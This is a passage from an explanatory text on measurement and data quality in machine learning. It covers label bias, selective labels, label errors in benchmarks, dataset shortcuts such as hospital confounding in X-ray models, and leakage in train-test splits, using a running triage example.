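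This happened because health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. With the number of chronic conditions held constant, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Even a perfect predictor of cost would therefore have given Black patients the same scores as healthier White patients. All the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination could each reduce the care that people receive.

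The researchers estimated the effect on places in the programme by simulating the replacement of healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap closed. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors' decisions did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with 18.3% if enrolment had been random among patients with similar scores.

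The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, changing only the label. For the 3% of patients with the highest scores, the results were:

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
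| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, but made much less difference to how well the models found expensive or ill patients.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the sample, the features and the training process, but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

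Some of that improvement was to be expected, because the new label included health and the researchers judged the result by a count of illnesses. They also did not test the health systems' assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. But few studies separate the effect of the label from that of the algorithm so clearly, and this one supports the middle form of the thesis because a better algorithm for predicting cost would not have helped.

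Finding such a gap requires information beyond the label. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* notes that observational data alone cannot show whether a difference between groups is real or comes from biased labels. Obermeyer and colleagues made progress because they had several other measures of health.

### Outcomes that earlier decisions hide

Using a recorded outcome, such as whether the caller was in hospital a week later, would let the practice avoid relying on opinions, but that outcome also depends on the treatment the caller received. Suppose a nurse booked in a caller with pneumonia, who got antibiotics that afternoon and stayed out of hospital. This call would be labelled "can wait". A program trained on such labels could learn to turn away the people whom the practice treats successfully.

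*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named the situation in which people's earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. For example, a court finds out whether a defendant would miss the trial only if the judge grants bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the same happens in many other systems that screen people in or out.

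Lenders usually have no repayment data for people they turned down. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an exception. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, approved 1,967 applications at random, including some that it would normally have rejected. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on their payments, compared with 39% of the customers it had accepted in the usual way.

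Testing a model only on accepted customers makes it look better than it is. In a simulation where all the outcomes were known, the default rate estimated this way for the borrowers a model picked was about 1.4%, but the actual rate was about 21%. Kozodoi and colleagues found that adding guessed labels for rejected applicants to the training data helped only modestly. Including rejected applicants in the evaluation, with estimated probabilities of default in place of labels, worked much better. On the Monedo data, it cut the typical error in a standard measure of ranking ability from 0.12 to 0.01.

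Courts cannot release defendants at random to complete a dataset, so they have to work with incomplete data. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that outcomes are missing for only one kind of disagreement between human decision makers and an AI system. If loan officers approved an applicant whom the system would reject, the repayment record shows who was right, but if they rejected an applicant whom the system would accept, there is no repayment record.

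Suppose an AI system would approve 500 loan applicants. Loan officers had approved 420 of them, and 42 of those defaulted. The other 80 never got a loan. If all 80 would have repaid, the default rate among the system's choices is 42 out of 500, or 8.4%. If all 80 would have defaulted, it is 122 out of 500, or 24.4%. Narrowing this range with the same data would require more assumptions.

In a randomised trial where only some officers get the system's advice, the lender can measure how the advice changes the quality of the officers' decisions. But D'Amour notes that even such a trial gives only a range, though a narrower one, for the quality of the system's decisions when it acts alone.

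A single figure requires stronger assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives one by assuming that the recorded features explain which outcomes are missing and that every kind of case had some chance of having its outcome observed. The first assumption fails if judges base decisions on something they notice in the courtroom that nobody records.

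The second can fail on its own. If judges never release a certain kind of defendant, a statistician has no outcomes for that kind to give extra weight. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, also find that standard corrections often fail even when everything relevant was recorded. They propose using cases on which experts consistently agree. This fills in some of the missing outcomes, but it relies on the experts being right when they agree.

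### Random and systematic label errors

People also make mistakes when they record a perfectly good measurement. Suppose, as a constructed case, that each test label is wrong with probability *e*, whatever the call is like, and that a model is right about the target concept with probability *a*. With two possible labels, the model scores a point if it and the label are both right, or if both are wrong:

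```
score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)
```

With *e* = 0.05, a model with a true accuracy of 98% scores 93.2%, and one with 96% scores 91.4%. Even a perfect model would score 95%. The label errors shrink the difference between the two models from 2 points to 1.8, but the better model still scores higher. This holds whenever fewer than half of the labels are wrong, although a small test set can reverse the order by chance.

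Systematic errors are worse. Suppose nurses again mislabel 5% of calls, but these are all calls from confused elderly people without a fever, who need a doctor and got "can wait". One model learned this pattern from the training labels. It is wrong about all of these callers and about another 1%. A second model is right about all of them but wrong about 2% of calls elsewhere:

| Model | True accuracy | Score on the nurses' labels |
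|---|---|---|
| Learned the nurses' error | 94% | 99% |
| Did not learn it | 98% | 93% |

The worse model scores 6 points higher, and a larger test set would only make the practice more confident in the wrong choice. Asking the nurses again would not reveal the problem either, because they would repeat the error. In the terms of *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies measurement theory to language models used as judges, random errors reduce reliability and systematic errors reduce validity.

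### Errors in standard test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. They first used a trained model to flag examples whose labels seemed unlikely. Five Mechanical Turk workers then examined each flagged example, or a sample of them in the largest collections, and chose the given label, the model's suggestion, both or neither. If fewer than three chose the given label, the researchers counted it as an error.

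By this rule, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong on average. The rate ranged from 0.15% in MNIST (handwritten digits) to about 10% in QuickDraw (sketches). For ImageNet it was almost 6%, or 2,916 of 50,000 images. Experts later found problems with 16% of a sample of ImageNet pictures that the model had not flagged, so ImageNet's true rate may be closer to 20%.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 published ImageNet models on the full test set. But on only the images whose labels the workers had corrected, the correction almost reversed the ranking. NASNet, a large network, fell from first to 29th, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first.

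Northcutt and colleagues then removed correctly labelled images at random to imitate a dataset with more errors. When the share of originally mislabelled images rose from 2.9% to about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50. They suggest that large models may be better at learning the annotators' systematic errors, so a smaller model could be the better choice where labels are poor.

The method may explain part of this reversal. No model can match both the original and the corrected label of the same image, so the more original labels a model matches, the fewer corrected ones it can match. The corrected labels were also suggestions from a ResNet-50 that the workers had confirmed, which may have favored the two top models, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. The result for the whole test is more secure, and it shows that wrong labels, at the error rates found in ImageNet, had little effect on which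 model appeared better.

### Mistakes and disagreements

Only about half of the 2,916 ImageNet "errors" are mistakes with a known correction. The workers agreed on a replacement label for 1,428 images. A majority thought that both labels fitted 597 images and that neither fitted 293, and there was no majority for the other 598. In IMDB, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative, 552 of the 725 errors had no majority. A review may have no correct label if the reviewer loves the acting and hates the plot.

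A majority vote works well for careless mistakes. If five nurses are each right on about 90% of calls and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right on about 99%. But if they share a misconception, the vote will confirm it. And if they disagree because some of them accept more risk than others, the vote only shows which attitude is most common.

To tell mistakes from disagreement, the practice could give the same nurses the same calls again a month later. A nurse who changes an answer either made a mistake or found the call a close one. If nurses repeat their answers but differ from each other, they probably have a real disagreement or read the instructions differently. If clearer instructions don't resolve the differences, the practice has to decide how much risk to accept. It could also use the share of nurses who said "today" as the label, so that the program learns which calls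 nurses disagree on.

Raw agreement between labellers can be misleading because some of it happens by chance. Two nurses who each marked 30% of calls "today" at random would agree on 58% of all calls (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58). Cohen's kappa corrects for this, and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If the nurses agree on 86% of calls, kappa is (0.86 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.67.

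### Taking many measurements

John Wentworth (2022), in *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*, argues that experiments usually measure something other than what the experimenter intended. Wentworth once worked for a start-up that tested changes to its sign-up pages, some of which seemed to bring in more users. When swapping two screens seemed to help, the team concluded that users cared more about one screen's content than the other's. Server logs later showed that slow loading put people off far more than anything on the pages did. The swap could have helped by putting an extra screen before the slow one.

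An experiment that only answers a yes-or-no question is especially vulnerable, because the experimenter has nothing else to examine. Wentworth recommends measuring many different things, in the hope that together they reveal what is going on. The essay retells the physicist Richard Feynman's story of a researcher whose rats kept returning to the door where they had last found food. Repainting the doors, disguising the smells and covering the corridor made no difference. The rats recognised the place by the sound of the floor, and they stopped returning to that door only when the researcher laid the corridor on sand.

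Wentworth bases the word "usually" on memory of past experiments, not on a count. Wentworth also claims that people who understand a situation well enough to measure what they intend can usually predict the result, and so learn nothing from measuring it. That seems too strong, since a nurse can know what a thermometer measures without being able to predict the patient's temperature.

The best objection from readers was that measuring more things produces more coincidences. If 20 independent measurements are all unrelated to the outcome, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% significance threshold. One reader suggested using the many measurements only to find a hypothesis, then stating it before testing it on new data. This solves the problem, but another reader replied that in medical research the second experiment often never happens because it costs too much.

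That reader preferred to rule out other explanations one at a time with careful controls. But the start-up had run controlled comparisons and still misread them, because researchers can only control for explanations they have thought of. Others doubted that it is practical to use the statistical methods Wentworth recommends for finding causes among many variables. Wentworth answered that good scientists already use the main idea informally when they look for the intermediate steps between a cause and its effect.

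Fixing labels often costs little. The practice could take 500 old calls and record for each one the nurse's decision, a panel's opinion, any hospital visit, whether the caller rang again within two days and how full the diary was. If the nurses and the panel disagree mostly on days when the diary was full, the label partly measures how many appointments were free. The practice could check this on another 500 calls before paying anyone to relabel all 10,000.

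## Choosing which cases to collect

The calls that the practice has on record all date from winter, so hardly any involve hay fever or heatstroke. Better labels can make those records more accurate, but they can't add more cases of either condition.

An experimenter would call this a failure of control. Someone who spreads a new fertiliser only on the sunny half of a field cannot tell whether the fertiliser or the sun made the wheat grow, even after weighing every ear. Dataset bias, a systematic difference between the collected cases and those the system will meet, often causes the same confusion. For example, the practice's early-morning emergency calls let the system use the hour as a shortcut.

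The best-known example of a shortcut in machine learning probably never happened. In the story, an army trains a neural network to find tanks in photographs. The network appears to work perfectly, but it has only learned to tell cloudy skies from sunny ones, because the pictures with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the pictures without tanks on sunny days. The details change from one telling to the next, and nobody has produced the original study. Other cases are well documented, and several of them come from hospitals.

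### A shortcut in numbers

Here is a constructed case with rounder numbers than before. Half of the practice's 10,000 calls are urgent, and all the labels are correct. Answering "today" to every call before eight and "can wait" to the rest gives the right answer for 90% of calls. Going by the symptoms gives the right answer for 85%. The two methods make their mistakes independently:

| Which method is right | Calls |
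|---|---|
| Both | 7,650 |
| Only the hour | 1,350 |
| Only the symptoms | 850 |
| Neither | 150 |

The two methods disagree on 2,200 calls, and the hour gives the right answer on most of them. The best possible function of the two therefore always uses the hour and ignores the symptoms. It scores 90%, including on held-out calls from the same practice. At other practices, where people ring at any hour for any reason, it scores 50%, no better than chance, whereas using the symptoms would still have scored 85%.

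Collecting more calls from the same practice does not help. Among 100,000 calls, when the hour and the symptoms predict different answers, the hour is right 13,500 times and the symptoms 8,500 times, which is even stronger evidence for relying on the hour instead of the symptoms.

Adding calls from other practices, where the hour predicts nothing, does help. In 1,000 such calls, the symptoms give the right answer and the hour the wrong one 425 times, and the opposite happens 75 times, so the symptoms lead by 350. The hour leads by 500 in the original records, so about 1,430 calls from other practices are enough to reverse the choice. The practice needs only about 590 if it seeks out calls where the hour misleads, such as heart attacks in the afternoon and repeat prescriptions at dawn.

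It may not need any new calls. In 1,000 of its own records, the hour gives the wrong answer. If the practice keeps all of those and a random 1,000 of the other 9,000, the hour is right exactly half the time and the learner has to use the symptoms. Throwing away four fifths of the data raises accuracy at other practices from 50% to 85%. But someone has to suspect the hour first, and the records have to include it. (Many training methods that are meant to resist such shortcuts need the same knowledge.)

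### Tools from experimental design

Statisticians worked out how to deal with these problems in trials of crops and medicines, long before anyone trained a neural network.

With random sampling, every call in the region during a whole year has the same chance of entering the dataset. Apart from chance variation, the sample resembles the region's calls in every respect, including those nobody thought of. But it also reproduces any correlation in those calls. If early calls are usually urgent throughout the region, the sample will contain that pattern, and a program that relies on it will work until the practices change their opening hours. Random samples also contain few rare cases. If one caller in 2,000 has meningitis, a sample of 10,000 calls will include about five cases.

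Blocking means dividing cases into groups by a nuisance factor, something that affects the data but is not the object of study, and making comparisons within each group. To block by hour and surgery, the practice could take equal numbers of urgent and non-urgent calls from every hour of the day and every surgery, so that neither would predict the label. But the dataset would then no longer show how common urgent calls are, so the practice would have to correct the program's probabilities afterwards.

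Controls are cases that lack the thing of interest but otherwise resemble the cases that have it. A program that must recognise heart attacks needs examples of chest pain from a pulled muscle, not just examples of sprained ankles. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* varies the controls to check whether models confuse COVID-19 with similar conditions. It redefines the two groups of X-rays from a hospital trust in Leeds, in one version counting every pneumonia as a positive case, whatever its cause. If a model meant for COVID-19 does just as well on that version, it may be responding to pneumonia in general.

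The last tool is to vary nuisance factors on purpose, for example by photographing the same chair from several angles against randomly chosen backgrounds. This is the most powerful of the four tools, but it requires control over the conditions. Researchers can't randomly assign pneumonia to patients, so most collectors of medical data can only select from cases that have already occurred.

### Telling datasets apart

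Adding calls from other practices weakens the link between hour and urgency in the data as a whole. But if something in a record shows where the call came from, a flexible learner may still use the hour for the first practice and the symptoms for the others. It would then do well on all of them, but nobody would know how well it would do at a practice outside the data. So it is useful to know how easily an algorithm can recognise the source of a case.

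In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) describe a game called "Name That Dataset". They took 1,000 images from each of 12 object-recognition collections and trained a classifier to identify which collection an image came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. This was partly because the collections had different purposes, with some containing street scenes and others single objects. But when Torralba and Efros used only cropped images of cars from five collections, a classifier still identified the right collection 61% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection showed cars mostly from the side, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

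They then trained a program to find images with cars on each of six collections and tested it on all six. Average precision, a measure of how well the program ranks images with cars above the rest, was 53.4 out of 100 when training and test images came from the same collection, and 27.5 when they did not. A high score on the training collection did not predict a high score on the others. Programs trained on Caltech-101 fell from 96.9 to 26.7, while those trained on PASCAL VOC fell only from 35.2 to 32.6. Some of these differences reflect the difficulty of each test rather than bias in the training data. For example, programs trained on ImageNet to find people scored higher on the other collections than on ImageNet itself.

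Torralba and Efros suggest four causes. Collectors select certain kinds of scene. Photographers take pictures in habitual ways, so that almost every mug in an image search has its handle on the right. Different labellers use different words for the same thing. And the pictures without a given object are too few or too narrow in range. If a program is trained on pictures where boats are always on water and water always has boats, it can identify the boats from the water alone. When the researchers drew the pictures without cars from all six collections, the score for detecting cars fell by 16% to 20% in three of them.

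The paper also estimates that, for a program tested on PASCAL VOC, one car example from another collection, LabelMe, is worth about 0.26 of a PASCAL example. Someone with 1,250 PASCAL examples who wanted a modest improvement would need around 50,000 from LabelMe. The paper describes the value of existing datasets for training real-world systems as "better than nothing, but not by much".

Torralba and Efros considered whether the algorithms were to blame rather than the datasets, since people learn to see in a small part of the world and manage well in the rest of it. They answered that if a dataset defines a car as the rear view of a racing car, no reasonable algorithm will apply the word to a family saloon seen from the side. That is fair for such an extreme case, but most of their datasets did contain ordinary cars, and a better algorithm might have learned more from them.

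### The same test on web-scale collections

After 2011, researchers built much larger and more varied collections. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024) repeated the test with three of them: YFCC (100 million pictures from Flickr), CC (12 million from the web) and DataComp (a billion from the web). A network trained on a million images from each correctly named the source of 84.7% of new images, where guessing would get 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

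As a control, Liu and He split a single collection at random into three "datasets" and trained networks to tell them apart. The networks could memorise small training sets, but on new images they did no better than chance. So the high scores on the actual collections come from real differences between them.

Later networks were better at detecting the differences, because an algorithm that is better at finding patterns is also better at finding accidental ones. AlexNet, a network from 2012, scored 77.8%, and the four later designs all scored over 80%.

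Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the networks told the datasets apart largely by the original size of the pictures. Researchers resize all images to the same dimensions before training, which leaves faint traces that depend on each picture's original size. When Saleknia and Sabokrou gave trained networks 1,000 meaningless textures, each 100 pixels square, the networks classified 75–83% of them as DataComp images. Pictures of that size are common in DataComp. Shrinking every picture to 112 pixels square before enlarging it again cut the networks' accuracy from 84–87% to 68–72%.

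Saleknia and Sabokrou also sorted the images into three groups by content, without using the dataset labels. The groups matched the three collections only 47% of the time, and the researchers conclude that the collections differ in content much less than people had thought. This argument is weaker than their evidence for the size traces, which is convincing. Sorting images into groups picks out the largest differences among them, so it can miss a smaller but real difference between two collections.

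Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, had already tried a test that avoids most of the problem. They had one model describe each picture, and trained another to identify which collection it came from using only the description. The second model was right for 64% of one-sentence captions and 66% of longer ones. A caption reveals little or nothing about resizing, so the collections must differ at least partly in what their pictures show. For example, YFCC has many outdoor scenes, and DataComp has many digital graphics.

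Even a perfect score on this test does not show which collection represents the world better, or whether the difference matters for a particular task. A poor score does not show that the collections are good either, because winter calls from the surgery next door might look just like the practice's own and have all the same gaps.

A more direct check for shortcuts is to hide the object and see whether the classifier can still label the picture. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes experiments in which classifiers saw only a small piece of background from each picture, with nothing in it that a person could interpret. They still named the object more often than chance in every collection tested. The effect was stronger in collections photographed in laboratories than in pictures from the web. Conditions can vary even in a laboratory.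 For example, if someone photographs the objects one after another while the lamp warms up, the light will differ from object to object.

### Text and conversations

Text collections are also easy for a model to recognise. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb are three sets of web pages for training language models, all filtered in similar ways from the same public archive. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained a small language model to tell them apart, and it correctly named the source of 74.8% of new texts, compared with 33.3% by guessing. When choosing only between C4 and FineWeb, it was right about 87% of the time, while two machine-learning researchers averaged 63%. Removing line breaks, list markers and other formatting lowered the model's score to 72%, so formatting explains only part of the difference.

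Models pick up these signatures from their training text. Mansour and Heckel had three published language models, each trained on a different collection, write text from a one-word prompt. A classifier trained only on the original collections identified the right collection for 89% of the generated texts. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* uses a similar test to identify which model wrote a given text.

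Mixing sources helped when the amount of text was fixed. Mansour and Heckel trained eight small models on 3.2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) each. Seven models each used a different collection, and one used an equal mixture. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. On Paloma, a benchmark with text from many kinds of source, the model trained on the mixture scored 41.2 and the others scored between 42.2 and 66.3. The best single collection was nearly as good as the mixture, so choosing the right source mattered far more here than mixing did.

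Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, studied seven collections of conversations between people and chatbots. Using only the users' messages, a classifier identified the right collection 53% of the time, compared with 14% by guessing. The researchers then selected conversations from three pairs of these collections so that both collections in each pair had the same mix of topics, requests and lengths. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points. Blocking, even when it balances a sensible list of factors, can therefore leave most of the difference between collections in place.

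The choice of collection affected later results. Suh and Chang trained one simulated user on each of the seven collections, and each simulated user brought the same 100 maths problems to the same assistant. The assistant solved between 9.6% and 26.8% of them, depending on the simulated user. The easier two collections were to tell apart, the worse a simulated user trained on one predicted the messages in the other, with a correlation of 0.80 or 0.86 depending on the base model. This is the best evidence that the naming test measures something that matters in practice, although one very distinctive collection, written by paid workers, probably accounts for part of the correlation.

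### Pneumonia at three hospitals

A model's ability to recognise the source of its data becomes dangerous when the source predicts the label. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had the label "pneumonia", compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were of patients too ill to go to the radiology department, and the hospital's labels also counted cases where the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

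The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

The score of 0.931 was misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the data. The same network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on NIH patients alone. The combined score was higher because Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases but only a fifth of those without pneumonia. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at any X-rays, would score 0.861. A network can easily learn to tell the two hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a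 separate one to do so, and it was right for over 99.9% of their X-rays. It used, among other things, the metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but most parts of the X-ray were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

The researchers then ran an experiment in which they changed only the link between hospital and disease. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, always with pneumonia in 5% of the whole set:

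| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at the NIH | AUC on new cases from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network design, the number of patients and the overall rate of disease stayed the same. The balanced set, an example of blocking by hospital, produced the lowest score on the familiar hospitals and the highest in Indiana. Balancing did not make the hospitals' X-rays look more alike, so the harm came from the link between hospital and disease rather than from the visible differences. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its scores are imprecise, but they fall steadily as the imbalance grows in either direction.

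Using one hospital would not necessarily have been better. In the original data, the network trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana (0.815) than those trained on the NIH alone (0.725) or Mount Sinai alone (0.756), though with so few cases these differences may be chance. Data from a single hospital can also contain shortcuts. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network told their pictures apart without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%).

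### Chest drains

Testing a system at a new hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Some shortcuts come from medical practices that are much the same everywhere, so testing at another hospital may not expose them.

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained to find 14 conditions in the same NIH collection. A radiologist reviewed the network's mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then recorded whether each case in the test set had one.

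Drains were present in 80% of the test cases with a pneumothorax. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. A pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually harmless once treated with a drain, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. The comparison does not prove that the network relied on the drain, because cases without one may also be harder to see. But a system meant to alert doctors to new cases will be used mostly on patients without drains, and the overall AUC of 0.87 overstates how well it works for them.

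A larger random sample of the hospital's X-rays would have contained drains in about the same proportion. The mistake was choosing the wrong population. Developers who want to detect untreated disease have to collect X-rays taken before treatment, even if that leaves them with far fewer.

Such subgroups are hard to find when nobody has recorded them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried an automatic method that grouped the pneumothorax cases by the network's internal representation of them, then compared groups with many and few errors. Drains were present in 84% of cases in the group with few errors and 17% in the group with many, a difference that a person looking at both groups would probably have noticed. The same method found little of use in a set of bone X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the standard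 check, which compares results across categories in the patients' records, misses anything about the image that the records leave out. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that methods for protecting weak subgroups usually assume that someone already knows who belongs to them.

### Patients with asthma

In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. But a system that learned readable rules from the same kind of data produced the strange rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients.

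The pattern in the data was real. According to slides by Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, people with asthma tend to seek help sooner, and doctors regard them as very high-risk and often admit them to intensive care. The treatment hid the danger, as it did with the practice's caller who had pneumonia. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference abstract on the case, notes that the lower risk holds only if doctors treat these patients quickly and aggressively. A hospital that followed the model's advice might have sent them home. The team judged the neural networks too risky and chose a simpler, slightly less accurate statistical model.

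This case is harder than the others because the pattern could appear even in a perfect random sample of patients, with every death recorded correctly. Other hospitals would show the same pattern, because they also take special care of people with asthma. The cases that would remove the pattern are patients with asthma and pneumonia who get no special care, and Caruana points out that collecting such cases would be unethical.

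In later slides, Caruana (2022) says that the same model suits a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients who receive the usual care. So whether asthma is a shortcut or a sound feature depends on how the prediction is used. A history of chest pain or heart disease also appeared to lower the risk. The neural networks had probably learned the same pattern, but people could see it only in the readable rules, so the choice of algorithm mattered here for readability rather than accuracy.

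### Photographs taken to order

Unlike doctors, photographers can set the conditions themselves, as in an experiment. Andrei Barbu and colleagues did this for ObjectNet, a test set they published in 2019. They paid people to photograph ordinary objects in their own homes and told them which background to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. A chair in a web photo usually stands upright on a floor, but in ObjectNet it may lie on its side on a bed, photographed from above.

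Classifiers trained on ImageNet did far worse on these pictures than on ImageNet's own test images, although people can easily recognise most of the objects. Barbu and colleagues offered no matching training set, to keep developers from fitting their systems to the new conditions.

The drop shows that the classifiers depended on typical views and settings. It does not predict how often they would fail in an ordinary photo app, because few people photograph chairs on beds. A robot that tidies up after children would encounter such chairs every day, so its developers should take the ObjectNet score more seriously. They would still have to consider the light, the camera and the kind of home, which the instructions did not control.

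## Designing the test

ObjectNet consists entirely of test pictures, so every decision its designers made was about testing. The medical practice gave its test much less thought. It set aside 2,000 of its 10,000 records, found that the program got 9% of them wrong, and took this as a measure of how well the program works.

### What a held-out score means

The 9% is a fair estimate if the 2,000 calls are a random sample of the calls the practice wants to know about and nobody used them in choosing the function. The error on the sample then differs from the error on all such calls only by chance. The standard error is the square root of 0.09 × 0.91 / 2,000, or 0.64 percentage points, so the true figure is probably between 7.7% and 10.3%.

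This reasoning works for any learning algorithm, even one that nobody understands, which is why held-out tests are so popular. But the conclusion covers only average agreement with the nurses' decisions on calls like those in the records. It doesn't establish how well the program will do in summer, or whether most of its mistakes fall on one small group, such as callers with diabetes.

### Splitting by call, person, site or date

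Suppose a patient with chronic bronchitis rang 15 times during the winter and got an appointment every time. If the practice splits its records at random, about 12 of these calls go into the training set and 3 into the test set. A flexible function can memorise this patient's age and usual temperature and get all three test calls right without learning anything about illness.

The practice could instead keep all of a person's calls on the same side of the split. It could also hold out whole surgeries, if it had records from several, or everything after a certain date:

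| Split by | What the score estimates |
|---|---|
| Call | Performance on more calls from the same people in the same period |
| Person | Performance on new patients of the same practice |
| Site | Performance at practices that supplied no data |
| Date | Performance in the weeks after training |

Which of these splits is right depends on the claim the test has to support. If only existing patients will ever use the program, it is fair for the same people to appear in both the training and the test data. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, describe a study whose split did not match its claim. The researchers claimed that their model could predict gene mutations from tissue images of new patients, but the training and test data contained images of the same patients.

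### Leakage

Leakage is information in the training data or the features that would not be available in real use and that inflates test scores. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish eight types, in three groups:

- The training and test data are not properly separated. There may be no test set at all, or the same case may appear twice. Researchers may also choose features, or fill in missing values, using the whole dataset.
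- A feature gives the answer away. One study predicted high blood pressure using, among other things, whether the patient took drugs for high blood pressure.
- The test cases do not come from the population that the claim is about. They may date from before the training data, depend on the training cases, or be a biased selection. A study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose.

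The third group stretches the usual meaning of "leakage", but the effect on the score is the same.

Some of these errors look like routine data preparation. Suppose the practice has five calls about meningitis and duplicates them so that each appears ten times, giving them more weight in training. If the practice then puts a random fifth of the records in the test set, almost every meningitis call there will have an identical copy in the training set. (The chance that all nine other copies also landed in the test set is about one in two million.) Splitting the records before duplicating any of them avoids the problem.

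Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had looked for leakage in their own fields. In 2023, they had 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together found leakage in 294 papers. By May 2024, the list on their project page, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields and 648 affected papers. One review found errors in 156 of 171 papers on law, and another in 18 of 122 papers on neuroimaging. The total does not measure how common leakage is in science as a whole, because the fields are not a random sample. It is probably too low for the fields it covers, since most reviewers read only the papers, not the code.

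### Predicting civil wars

Kapoor and Narayanan also examined in detail the prediction of civil wars from features such as a country's income and form of government. They found 124 papers, of which 12 focused on predicting civil war, tested their models on held-out data and shared all their code and data. Four of the 12 claimed that complex models, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old method that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. These four, all from leading journals, were the only ones of the 12 in which Kapoor and Narayanan found errors.

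In one paper, the researchers filled in missing values using the training and test data together. Two others misused a dataset whose missing values had already been filled in, and the fourth used proxies for the outcome as features. After correction, the complex models did no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In the other, their lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. Leakage had raised the scores of both kinds of model, but the complex ones gained more because they pick up accidental patterns more easily.

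So the apparent success of better algorithms came from errors in handling the data. Complex models may still help with such problems, but civil wars are rare, and a small test can hide a real advantage as easily as it can suggest a false one. Another paper that Kapoor and Narayanan checked had only 11 outbreaks of war in its test set, and its model's AUC of 0.85 had a 95% confidence interval from 0.66 to 0.95.

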